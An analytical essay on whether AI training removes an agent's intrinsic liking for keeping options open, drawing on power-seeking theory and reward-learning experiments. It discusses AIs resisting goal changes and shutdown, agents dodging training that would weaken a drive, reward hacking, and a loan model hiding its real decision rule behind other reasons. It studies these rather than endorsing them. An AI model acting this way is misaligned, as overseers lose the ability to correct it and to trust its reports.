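Training won't necessarily remove a liking for keeping options open just because a capable agent could do without it. For training to remove it, the liking has to change what the network does during training in a way that lowers the score. The algorithm also has to find a change to the parameters that weakens the liking without damaging useful behaviour enough to outweigh the gain.

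Yudkowsky and Soares argue that human-style curiosity is unnecessary, but they do not expect training to produce a mind free of surplus drives. They write that language models may end up with "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did", where a terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. In one example, an AI wants 200 different things, including code that uses memory elegantly. That preference was once useful for another goal, and gradient descent left it in place after the AI had outgrown the goal. An intrinsic liking for options could arise in the same way, from training in which keeping options open had usually helped. Soares also says he does not rule out an AI developing something vaguely like a human drive.

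They do suggest one way a drive could disappear without training. An AI that starts with a basic curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation if it gets the opportunity, since an agent with limited resources gets more of what it wants by using them well.

This suggestion applies only to some drives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to be changed into one that wants happiness, because the change would lead to fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued open options for themselves would have a reason to keep that value. An AI would agree to give up the drive only if its other goals outweighed it, or if it saw the drive only as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in a footnote, where they limit the pressure towards efficiency to AIs that don't prefer to pursue information "in an emotional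 way".

Gwern comes closer to claiming that training prevents such drives, because he describes agents that training has made "ruthlessly optimal". But he is mostly explaining why a network that starts from scratch would never learn a useless drive. Many current systems learn to predict human text before they are trained for reward, and may pick up human habits from it. Reward training would then have to weaken an existing habit, which is a different task from never producing it.

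### What developers select for

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a related conclusion in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) by comparing what natural selection and AI development select. He points out that natural selection acts on whole organisms, and that every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before everything else. AI developers select parameters, network designs, training methods and data. They keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about, and the system's own survival is not part of that objective.

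Drexler compares training AI systems to breeding domestic animals. Breeders chose dogs for work and companionship and cattle for docility and milk, and the animals became less fit for the wild. Developers likewise choose systems that are useful and pleasing to people. Drexler doesn't mention options, but the comparison suggests that developers would reject an assistant that kept spending its users' time or money on alternatives they would never need. It also suggests a limit, because developers can reject only what they notice, and a user may be pleased with an assistant that keeps every option open.

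In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay substantially and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new title describes the argument better, because even the first version allowed that AI systems can pursue goals and preserve themselves under some conditions. In the revision, Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. He also accepts the argument for instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. He objects only to applying it to systems that don't act on final goals.

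In both versions, Drexler describes how a language model could pick up human drives by imitation. The training text comes from people who want to go on living, seek power and plan for the long term, and a model can reproduce these patterns in contexts where they fit. A model could presumably pick up a habit of keeping options open in the same way. Drexler thinks such learned patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context.

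His argument explains why a survival drive might not arise, but it gives less reason to expect training to remove a habit that already exists. If a trait isn't part of the objective and doesn't affect the score, training exerts no pressure to strengthen or weaken it. In animals, a trait that selection no longer maintains can decay as mutations accumulate. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart to this, although some training methods shrink parameters that contribute little. Keeping options open is also more closely tied to the objective than survival is, because many tasks reward it directly.

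Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them instincts for self-preservation and dominance. *The Selfish Machine* replies with a more formal version of the contrast with evolution, arguing that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it from above.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also takes up Drexler's point and goes further, writing that current systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them and that without a request they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time". But a network that plays the door game also does nothing until someone starts a game, and we can't infer from that whether it will rescue too many doors once it is playing.

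### What the agent would still pay for

If this view is right, a trained agent may still keep many options open, but it will not give up more for an option than the option is worth to it. In the game with two rooms, it would still make every early rescue, just as an agent that valued open doors for their own sake would.

The lack of an intrinsic drive is therefore little comfort to someone who worries that an AI will resist losing its options. Soares expects a capable AI to avoid its own destruction with a healthy margin of safety, whether or not it has anything like a survival instinct. An agent that needed an option for its plans could defend it as firmly as an agent that valued the option for its own sake. The two would behave differently only once the option stopped being useful.

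### The cost of calculating

The main objection to the view is that calculating an option's value takes a lot of effort. To get the exact figure, an agent would have to consider everything it might do and everything it might then learn. Even with three rooms and only two possible payoffs, each click can go six ways, so ten clicks can go about 60 million ways. Shortcuts greatly reduce this number in simple games, but few real decisions are that simple. A rough preference for keeping options open takes almost no effort to apply, and it may lose the agent less than the calculation would.

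Chess programs also rely on approximations. Traditional ones give the queen a fixed value of about nine pawns because they can't search to the end of the game. AlphaZero has no such fixed value, but it still uses estimates, which it learned from the results of its games. The chess analogy shows that a program can learn to value the queen without a designer assigning the queen a value, but not that the program can do without approximations.

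The reply is that calculation takes less effort as systems become more capable. Replacing a rough rule with a calculation is worthwhile whenever the rule would lose more than the calculation does. In the example with the 4-point liking, the mistake loses 2.5 points when one click remains. An agent does better to keep the liking if calculating would lose it 3 points, and to calculate if that would lose it only 1. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could work out what is worth investigating from far fewer examples than natural selection needed, and with finer distinctions.

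Gwern's account of meta-learning suggests another reply, which doesn't depend on superintelligence. Training can do most of the calculating in advance. A network that has played millions of games with two rooms doesn't need to work out the option value each time. It can apply a learned rule, which is to rescue a door when more than two clicks will remain, and this takes almost no computation. But the rule is reliable only in games like the ones in training.

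Greater capability may also make the calculation harder, because more capable systems take on harder decisions. A system planning a months-long project has many more options to value than a player with three doors, and has to look much further ahead. Valuing those options may still take too much computation, even if the system could value the three doors perfectly.

The reply also depends on the system already being capable. One reader of Soares's post grants that a superintelligence could arrive at curious behaviour through planning, but asks "how do you get there?" The reader expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives by default, because such drives help a system improve while it is still learning.

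## The view that the drive lasts because it usually pays

A system that can calculate what an option is worth doesn't need to like options, but no system starts out able to do that. An agent still learning doesn't know what its options will yield or, often, which actions lead to them. A built-in preference for trying things may help it more than a reward that just copies its designer's goal. Researchers have tested this with small simulated foraging animals and later with neural networks.

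### Choosing a reward for a learner

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and designers usually make the reward the same as their own goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two. As in the boxes experiment described earlier, an outer search chooses the reward that leads to the highest fitness, which here can be any measure of the designer's goal over a whole lifetime. The best reward function, r*, is

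r* = arg max_r E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, in which an agent learns with reward function r in a randomly drawn environment. F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over environments and the chance events in each life.

The search includes a reward function that copies fitness, so the best reward function in the search can't do worse than that one. It can do better because the agent has to learn, and fitness signals may come too rarely to learn from.

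Singh and colleagues also ran the boxes experiment with food from the start. Under the winning rewards, eating earned the most, but a hungry animal also earned 0.1 or 0.2 when a box came half open, though a half-open box added nothing to its fitness. These animals ran between the two boxes and ate from both. Animals whose reward copied fitness mostly waited beside one box until it closed and they could open it again.

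In the second experiment, a bird is on a grid of nine squares, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it, but the model represents the world only by what the bird sees at each moment, so it keeps no record of which corridors the bird has already checked. The search could add a novelty reward to the reward for eating. The novelty reward grew with the time since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The table gives the average number of worms over 200 simulated lifetimes.

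| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck because its model predicted worms where it had eaten before. The novelty reward kept it moving between corridors for its whole life, much like a player who keeps visiting all three doors. Here the habit helps because the food keeps moving. But the experiment has no penalty for keeping a corridor available, so it is only indirect evidence about keeping options open.

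The added reward also has to be the right size. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto put a simulated animal in a world with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counted towards fitness, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward that only copied fitness penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around it helped. Some rewards made animals so keen to avoid thirst that they drank far more and ate less. A search of this kind would therefore keep a liking for options only at about the strength that improves fitness.

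Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards for the same world by evolving small programs. When he gave the programs up to four irrelevant variables, the search quickly learned to ignore them.

Niekum also explains why the effects of some added rewards last and others fade. A shaping reward speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. It has the same effect as giving the agent different first guesses about how good each situation is, so experience eventually overrides it. The rewards in these experiments change the problem the agent is solving, and further learning doesn't remove their effects. By the same reasoning, a liking for options would fade if it were only an optimistic first guess, but last if it were part of the reward.

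### Why the agent's limits matter

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that added rewards help because they make up for an agent's limits, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from them. For example, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would not need a taste for novelty.

Sorg and colleagues tested this by varying how far ahead the bird could plan. In this version the bird could see the worm and never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to find a route. For each planning depth from zero to nine, they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty.

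At depth zero, the bird doesn't plan, so it moves at random whatever its reward. At a depth of eight or more, it plans well enough that the reward for eating is already the best one. The added reward helped at depths in between, where in some cases a bird with it did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead without it.

Sorg and colleagues also compared the forgetful bird with one that kept track of where the worm could be. With the best added reward, the forgetful bird got 0.0745 worms a step, compared with 0.0060 for random movement and 0.1153 for the bird that kept track. A taste for novelty therefore made up for much of the forgetful bird's lack of memory, but not all of it.

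This supports both sides. Calculation beats a drive when the agent can do the calculation, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But eight steps is enough only because the grid is tiny. As *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) points out, all practical agents have limits on computing power, data or how they represent the world. A drive may still help a more capable agent if that agent also faces harder problems.

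But the best added reward doesn't always favour more options. In another of Sorg's experiments, the shortest route to the worm ran through a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. With a reward only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side. The best added reward penalised places where the bird's predictions were often wrong, so it avoided the room and took the long way round. It then ate 0.0895 worms a step, up from 0.0138 and close to the best possible 0.0903. An agent's limits can therefore make it useful to avoid some options as well as to keep others.

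### When gradient descent learns the reward

Trying thousands of reward functions one by one works only if they are very simple. Sorg, Lewis and Singh instead improved the reward function in small steps during the agent's life (*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, 2010). Zheng, Oh and colleagues made the reward function a neural network and trained it by gradient descent across many lifetimes (*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, 2019).

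Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a new task. Policy gradient changes the policy so that it earns more of the learned reward. The task's own reward doesn't train the policy directly. The algorithm then works out how a small change to the reward network would have changed the policy, and how that would have changed the task reward over the lifetime. It moves the reward network's parameters, η, in the direction

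∇J(η) = E[G · ∇_θ ln π(a|s) · ∇_η θ]

J(η) is the average task reward that agents collect over a lifetime of learning from this reward network, and G is the task reward still to come in the current lifetime. The first two factors are the policy gradient described earlier, with G in place of Q. The last factor is the effect of the reward network on the policy's parameters, θ. The next agent inherits only the reward network and learns its policy from scratch.

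In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a set of rooms. The goal stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 attempts but moved between lifetimes. A good reward would lead the agent to places it hadn't visited until it found the goal, and then straight back there on later attempts. Zheng and colleagues report that learned rewards can capture both exploring and using what the agent finds. They conclude that a reward for seeking information can emerge without anybody designing it, if it is useful for the tasks.

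Gradient descent can therefore create a drive as well as remove one. The reward network also takes the agent's whole history as input, so it can stop rewarding exploration when there is nothing left to find. A preference for keeping options open that developed this way might waste very little.

Whether an agent comes to prefer keeping its options open also depends on what the outer process scores. An earlier version of the method scored only one attempt at a time. Zheng and colleagues point out that this could not reward exploring in one attempt to do better in the next, so they scored the whole lifetime instead. An agent would have no reason to develop a preference for open options if their benefits came only after scoring stopped.

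*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an update of this kind for agents that don't learn by policy gradient. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested a reward found by search under conditions different from those of the search. His agents were neural networks that learned grid puzzles with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They earned the task reward plus a reward for relieving four artificial needs: to see something new, to pick things up, to put them down, and to open or close doors and boxes. The search set how much each need mattered, how far each event relieved it and how fast the need came back.

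The winning reward helped on a puzzle that the search had not used. Agents with it did better than agents with only the task reward and agents with a standard novelty bonus. But they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs, while agents given a reward with needs that Metoyer had fitted to that puzzle by hand solved it in all 20.

He then added one action to a puzzle from the search. The action only set all four needs to zero, and the agent received the full reward for relieving them. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which was lower than the rate for agents with the task reward alone. A drive that had helped on every task became harmful when the agent could satisfy it without doing anything useful. A liking for open doors could become harmful in the same way if an agent acquired it in games with worthwhile doors and later played a game full of worthless ones.

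### A reward for reachable futures

The rewards so far pay for novelty, opening boxes or avoiding thirst, and none pays for options as such. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed one that does in 2005, under the name empowerment. It measures how much an agent's next n actions can affect what its sensors will then register:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of n actions, S is what the sensors register afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could pick its actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

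Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. From a square in the open, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach three squares (1.58 bits), and at the end of a corridor it can reach two (1 bit). An agent rewarded for empowerment would leave the corridor and stay away from corners, even if the grid contained nothing it could use.

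If we count only which room it can enter next, a player in the door game has 1.58 bits of choice with three doors and 1 bit after one door vanishes. If the player earned an extra cent per bit on every click, losing the door would reduce its earnings by 0.58 cents a click, so giving up 3 cents to rescue the door would pay for itself within six clicks. The player would rescue even doors it knew to be worthless, which is a clear case of intrinsic option-seeking.

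The result depends on what the player's sensors detect. If the player could perceive only how much a room paid, three rooms with the same fixed payoff would count as one state, and keeping all three open would add nothing to empowerment. Even then, a room that always paid less would still count as an extra option.

Such a reward is most useful before the agent has a task, or while it can't yet tell which states will matter. Once the agent can work out what its options are worth, the reward has the same drawback as the preference for open doors in the earlier example.

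### Why most goals favour open options

An agent may also keep options open when its reward function doesn't directly reward doing so. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) examines how many possible reward functions make this the best thing to do.

Suppose an agent can go left into a room or right into a hallway that leads to two other rooms. Once it enters a room, it must stay there. Each room gives a different reward per step, and the agent's goal is to maximize its long-run average reward, so the extra step through the hallway doesn't matter. There are six ways to assign three rewards to three rooms, and in four of them the best room is on the right, so going right is best for two-thirds of the assignments, whatever the three rewards are.

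Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that everything the agent could do after one choice has a matching counterpart after another choice, and that the second choice may offer more besides. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, the second choice is then optimal for at least half of the resulting reward functions. They also define the power of a state s as

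POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. If each room's payoff is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the room on the left has a power of 1/2. The hallway has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such payoffs.

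The theorem supports the idea that AI systems can learn to keep options open as a means to their goals. Developers train systems for many different goals, and if keeping options open is useful for most of them, training will often reinforce it. But the theorem doesn't support the idea that a system will value options for themselves. The agent goes right because the best room is there, and once it is in that room, it has no reason to return to the hallway.

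The theorem also leaves out any penalty for keeping options open. If all three rooms gave the same reward, going left and going right would be equally good, and any penalty for going right would make left the better choice. The theorem concerns agents that already act optimally, and it counts each shuffled reward function equally, whereas developers pick particular ones. How often training reinforces keeping options open therefore depends on the tasks developers choose.

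### A preference that learning leaves behind

People's liking for choice may be a side effect of something useful. In 2014 Jeffrey Cockburn, Anne Collins and Michael Frank gave people a learning task in which they sometimes chose between pictures and sometimes had to take the one they were given. People later preferred pictures they had chosen freely to equally rewarding ones they had been made to take, but mainly when those pictures usually brought a reward.

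Cockburn and colleagues explain this by a bias in learning. The brain raises its estimate of an option's value when the result is better than expected, and they propose that it raises the estimate more if the person chose the option freely. Suppose a freely chosen picture gives a reward of 1 on 75 per cent of trials and nothing otherwise. If better-than-expected results move the estimate twice as strongly as worse-than-expected ones, the estimate V settles where 0.75 × 2 × (1 − V) = 0.25 × V, at about 0.86. For an equally good picture that the person had to take, the estimate would settle at 0.75.

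Cockburn and colleagues suggest that the bias toward choice comes from a mechanism that helps the brain credit the right action for a reward. A person's own choice is usually better evidence about which actions work than something that happened to them. If so, natural selection could keep the mechanism because it helps learning, and the bias would persist as a side effect. They found that a variant of a gene involved in dopamine-based learning predicted how the bias varied with a picture's value, which fits this account.

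This view doesn't explain all the evidence. If people's estimates were inflated, that should have shown up when Munuera and colleagues asked them about the odds, but it didn't. Still, what people feel about a picture may differ from what they say about its odds.

The standard policy gradient update has no such bias, because it has no separate rule for better-than-expected results after a free choice. This explanation is about brains, but a network could still develop a preference for options as a by-product of some other useful mechanism.

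### Means that become ends

A more ambitious argument is that competition turns useful means into final goals. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace argues against one form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant machine that wants only paperclips could exist, but argues that it would tend to lose to agents whose goals depend directly on intelligence, on keeping options open and on understanding more of the world.

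According to this argument, a narrow goal is a burden. The machine has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its picture of the world changes, and it has to refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. Rivals that want capability for its own sake don't have to do either. Lumpenspace writes that "what begin as means under selection harden into ends".

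The main evidence for this view is human history. An urge to explore the next valley grew into cosmology. People now care about abstract mathematics and invent birth control, though selection favoured neither for its own sake. Lumpenspace rightly calls human values weak evidence. People also kept their taste for sugar, which counts against reading too much into the other examples.

Critics of the essay replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, and nobody denies that competition favours some goals over others. If so, the essay may be right about competition without refuting the thesis. Another reader doubted that intelligence would win, noting that ants do very well by fitting their surroundings closely and suggesting that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might beat a few clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for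 control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt.

The argument has a more serious gap on the question of options. An agent that wants paperclips can gather resources and keep options open for as long as that helps. Lumpenspace concedes this, but replies that it doesn't settle which kind of agent lasts longer. Agents that value options for their own sake will last longer only if they do better than agents that merely calculate when options are useful. Sorg and colleagues found such an advantage in limited planners, but it vanished once the planner could plan far enough ahead. The essay is about extremely capable agents, for which the advantage should be smallest unless keeping a narrow goal in view takes a lot of effort. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate how much effort it takes.

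The essay lists findings that would count against this view. One would be that a self-modifying system keeps the goals it inherited, without drifting towards a general preference for more options. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence.

### Training without a search for rewards

Most AI training involves neither competition between agents nor an outer process that searches for a reward. The experiments by Singh, Zheng and Metoyer show what happens when a process selects the reward based on how well an agent learns from it. If the reward stays fixed, it can't come to favor novelty, however useful that would be.

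The difference is smaller in practice than it looks, because developers often do the outer search by hand. They try a reward, see what the agent learns, and add a bonus or change a weight if it learns badly. Some have automated this process. Metoyer cites Ma and colleagues, who used language models to write reward code and an evolutionary search to improve it. They report that the resulting rewards outperformed ones written by experts on most of their tasks. A bonus for keeping options open could survive such a process if it raised scores, but it would be part of the developers' reward, and they could see it in the code and remove it.

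A drive could also form inside the network while the objective stays fixed. Many agents learn to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation, and if having several options usually leads to more reward, the estimates for such situations will be high. Singh and colleagues compare these estimates to what psychologists call secondary rewards, such as a sound that an animal comes to like because food follows it. An agent that relied on a rough estimate would sometimes give up reward for useless options, much as if it liked having them.

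Unlike a primary reward, a secondary one loses its appeal if the thing it predicts stops coming. Likewise, an agent's estimate of the value of spare options would fall if it kept training where they were worthless, because its predictions would keep turning out too high. If the developers stop training before the agent meets such cases, its parameters stay as they are, and it will go on treating spare options as valuable.

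## The view that the drive survives wherever training does not measure its cost

If keeping options open never lowers the training score, training won't weaken the habit, however much it costs somebody later.

Training can fail to measure the cost of keeping options open in two ways. It may never include a situation where the habit is costly, for example if doors in the training games are threatened only early, while plenty of clicks remain. Or the situation may come up, but the score leaves out the cost. Suppose an assistant holds refundable hotel rooms in three cities for a client who has already chosen a city. This ties up the client's money, but it doesn't affect a score based only on whether the trip went well.

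Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes training in similar terms in its behavioral selection model. A motivation leads the agent to act in certain ways during training, the actions earn a score, and the update strengthens or weakens whatever produced them. Training therefore selects motivations by the behaviour they cause during training, regardless of what they would make the agent do in other situations.

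### Three agents with the same score

Suppose three agents play the earlier two-room game. The first wants the player to earn as much as possible, which is the task. The second wants a high score, which is the number the training algorithm receives. The third wants the player to earn points but also has the 4-point liking for open doors described earlier.

| Situation | Wants earnings | Wants a high score | Wants earnings and likes open doors |
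|---|---|---|---|
| A door is about to vanish, with many clicks left | Rescues it | Rescues it | Rescues it |
| A door is about to vanish, and a rescue would leave one click | Lets it go | Lets it go | Rescues it and loses 2.5 points on average |
| A fault adds 100 to the score for a click that pays the player nothing | Ignores the fault | Uses the fault | Ignores the fault |

If only the first situation comes up in training, the three agents act alike and get the same score. Once they always make the best choice, the average policy gradient update is zero, so training does not tend to turn one kind of agent into another.

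Adding games with one click left would disadvantage the agent that likes open doors. Adding games with the fault would favour the agent that wants a high score over both others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that attending to whatever assigns the score is a reliable way to do well under almost any reward function, so a model might develop it into a general drive. A liking for open doors helps only where the doors are worth having, so training on a wide mix of tasks should select against it more strongly than against a desire for reward.

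When several motivations earn the same score, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points to the built-in biases of the network and the algorithm to explain which one the network learns. A proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training, may be easier to learn because progress towards it shows up more often. Open doors could be such a proxy, since the agent sees them at every click and finds out only later what they were worth. This is a guess about what networks learn easily, though.

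Training would probably penalise a strong liking for options. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal. It learned to circle the goal without ever arriving. An agent that cared mostly about having options might likewise stay in a hallway, earning no reward, because entering any room would close off the others. The liking is more likely to survive if it is weak or affects the agent's choices only in situations that training leaves out.

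### How rare the revealing situations have to be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner. In those mazes, a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that looks for the cheese, so training on them does not penalize it. The two perform differently only when the cheese is somewhere else.

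Let α be the share of training mazes that reveal the difference, and scale the scores so that they run from 0 to 1. The mouse that heads for the corner loses nothing in the other mazes and at most 1 in each revealing maze, so

average loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α

Training never reaches the best possible average exactly. If it stops within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, the mouse that heads for the corner is good enough to pass. That mouse could miss the cheese in most mazes after training, if most of them have the cheese elsewhere.

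The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether training produces it. They trained neural networks with different shares of revealing mazes, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, the networks kept pursuing the wrong goal unless about 10 per cent or more of the mazes were revealing. In a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish, and the wrong goal was to reach the dish, about 1 per cent was enough. Much longer training helped only slightly in that version.

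These percentages may not apply to other tasks, and the size of the loss from each mistake matters as well as how often the mistake happens. A mouse that misses the cheese loses the whole reward. But if the mistaken rescue in the table happens in one game in a hundred, the 2.5 points it loses average out to only 0.025 points a game, out of several hundred earned. A preference for keeping options open could therefore seem good enough in training even if situations that reveal it were fairly common.

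Even when a situation comes up often, training may not show how much reward the agent loses by keeping options open, because policy gradient learns only from actions the agent takes. An agent that has learned to keep every door open never plays a game in which it lets one close, so training cannot compare the two choices unless it also rewards the agent for varying its actions.

People can have the same difficulty. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses fears that survive thousands of harmless encounters. Someone terrified of spiders may never learn that garden spiders are harmless, because the fear itself makes each encounter unpleasant. Byrnes also describes people who deliberately avoid an experience because it would change what they want, as he avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted. An agent that understood its own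 training might likewise protect a liking for options by avoiding situations that would weaken it.

### Habits that have stopped helping

A habit that helps early in training may persist after it stops helping. Researchers have looked for such habits in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. Training often scores only the answer, so useless reasoning does not directly lower the score.

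In *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), Caleb Biddulph writes that he used to expect reinforcement learning to make every word of this reasoning useful. He changed his mind because the algorithm samples several responses and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, including any sentences in them that contributed nothing. A model may also need to write out its reasoning at first and later learn to reach the answer without it. The score then no longer depends on the reasoning, but the model may keep writing it. Biddulph calls this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function.

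His main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a language model to decide on loan applications. The reward favoured approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, the model followed this rule in 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason and instead cited things like income and age. When a Canadian spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, the model called this a minor concern, but it cited a high risk of default for an otherwise identical American.

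At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model answer immediately. It followed the rule 73.6 per cent of the time with the original instructions and 81.3 per cent with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was vestigial, and thinks accuracy fell only because the model wasn't used to answering this way. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so a model that approved everyone would score about 50 per cent. The trained model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over that baseline.

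Another test suggests that the model did use its reasoning. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality, kept the reasoning and asked for a new recommendation. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same, in line with the old reasoning despite the new nationality. One reader replied that the model probably decides first, writes reasoning to match and then reads its decision back from the reasoning because that is easy. The reader predicted that this reliance would disappear with longer or more varied training.

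Training also rewarded the model for including a section for reasoning, because that section was part of the required format. Using the right format earned up to 0.5 points, on top of up to 2 for a correct recommendation. The experiment is therefore better evidence that useless content can survive than that a model will keep a whole useless section when nothing rewards it.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested a small language model on 40 kinds of task, rewarding it based on its answers. They cut the reasoning short at each point and measured how much this changed the probability of the model's final answer. On 18 tasks, the measure ended below 0.1 (zero would mean the cuts made no difference). On the tasks with the lowest values, the model had in effect settled on an answer before it began to reason,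 but it still wrote the reasoning.

When they then added the same measure to the reward, the answers came to depend more on the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is good evidence for the view that training leaves unmeasured traits unchanged, because the same method changed the trait once the reward included it. *Beyond Semantics* similarly reports that reinforcement learning made models' solutions more accurate without making their reasoning more valid.

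Useless reasoning doesn't always last, however. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning grew longer early in training, then shrank. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that saw several candidate solutions to each problem soon wrote almost no reasoning of its own. Removing the reasoning step made its results only slightly worse.

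Training can also penalize a habit without anyone intending it. Biddulph suggests that a model may learn to leave out words because very long responses sometimes run out of room and fail. He also agrees with a reader that an explicit penalty for length would probably remove vestigial reasoning.

The comparison with options depends on how much keeping them open lowers the training score. A useless paragraph often doesn't lower it at all, and neither do the spare hotel rooms. A useless rescue in the door game does lower the score, so training discourages it at least somewhat.

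### Waste that comes with something useful

Sometimes the score includes the waste, but training can't remove the wasteful habit without also removing a useful one. Suppose a network plays the game with two rooms, and its choices can't depend on how many clicks are left, so it must rescue threatened doors always or never. With n clicks left after the rescue, the average gain is 2.5n − 5 points. If n is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 49, the gain averages 56.25 points, so training will lead the network to rescue every threatened door. It will do so even though a rescue loses 5 points when no clicks remain and an average of 2.5 when one does, because early rescues gain far more.

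Training can teach the network to distinguish the two cases if its input includes the number of clicks left, but the only reward for learning the distinction is avoiding a small loss. Larger networks also use many of the same parameters for different decisions, so a change that weakens a useless rescue may disturb a useful one.

It can be hard to tell whether something that seems useless really is. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested 14 language models and found that several wrote partly garbled reasoning followed by perfectly readable answers. When he cut off one model's reasoning where it became badly garbled and made the model answer, wrong answers rose by 36 per cent. Yet when the model answered the same question many times, the readability of its reasoning was almost unrelated to whether its answer was right (an average correlation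 of 0.061).

Jose suggests that the garbled words do no reasoning themselves but have come to trigger reasoning steps. Biddulph replied that the model may simply have been confused by losing text it was used to. Another reader pointed out that the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later, and a third had trouble reproducing the garbled text in one of the models. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the garbled words were useful.

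If Biddulph is right about the confusion, that confusion could also help preserve useless habits. Gradient descent may keep a useless habit if slightly weakening it disrupts the model's other behaviour and lowers the score, even though the model could eventually do just as well without the habit.

### When longer training makes things worse

Byrnes argues that training an AI for longer to remove leftover desires has its own danger. He considers a hypothetical future AI that works somewhat like a brain, with two learning processes. One builds the AI's knowledge of the world, such as the fact that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other adjusts the AI's desires to fit its reward, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

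If the second process stops too soon, the AI's desires are what Byrnes calls under-sculpted. They may depend on what the AI happened to experience early on, and they may not apply sensibly to new situations. If the process continues, the desires become over-sculpted, fitting the reward more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. For instance, if the reward includes people's approval, the AI may learn to force people to approve.

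An agent might like keeping options open because it was trained too little, and more training would have removed the liking. But training could also reward a habit it might otherwise have ignored. If the people who rate a travel assistant give higher marks when it holds several bookings, even ones they never use, longer training would make it hold more of them.

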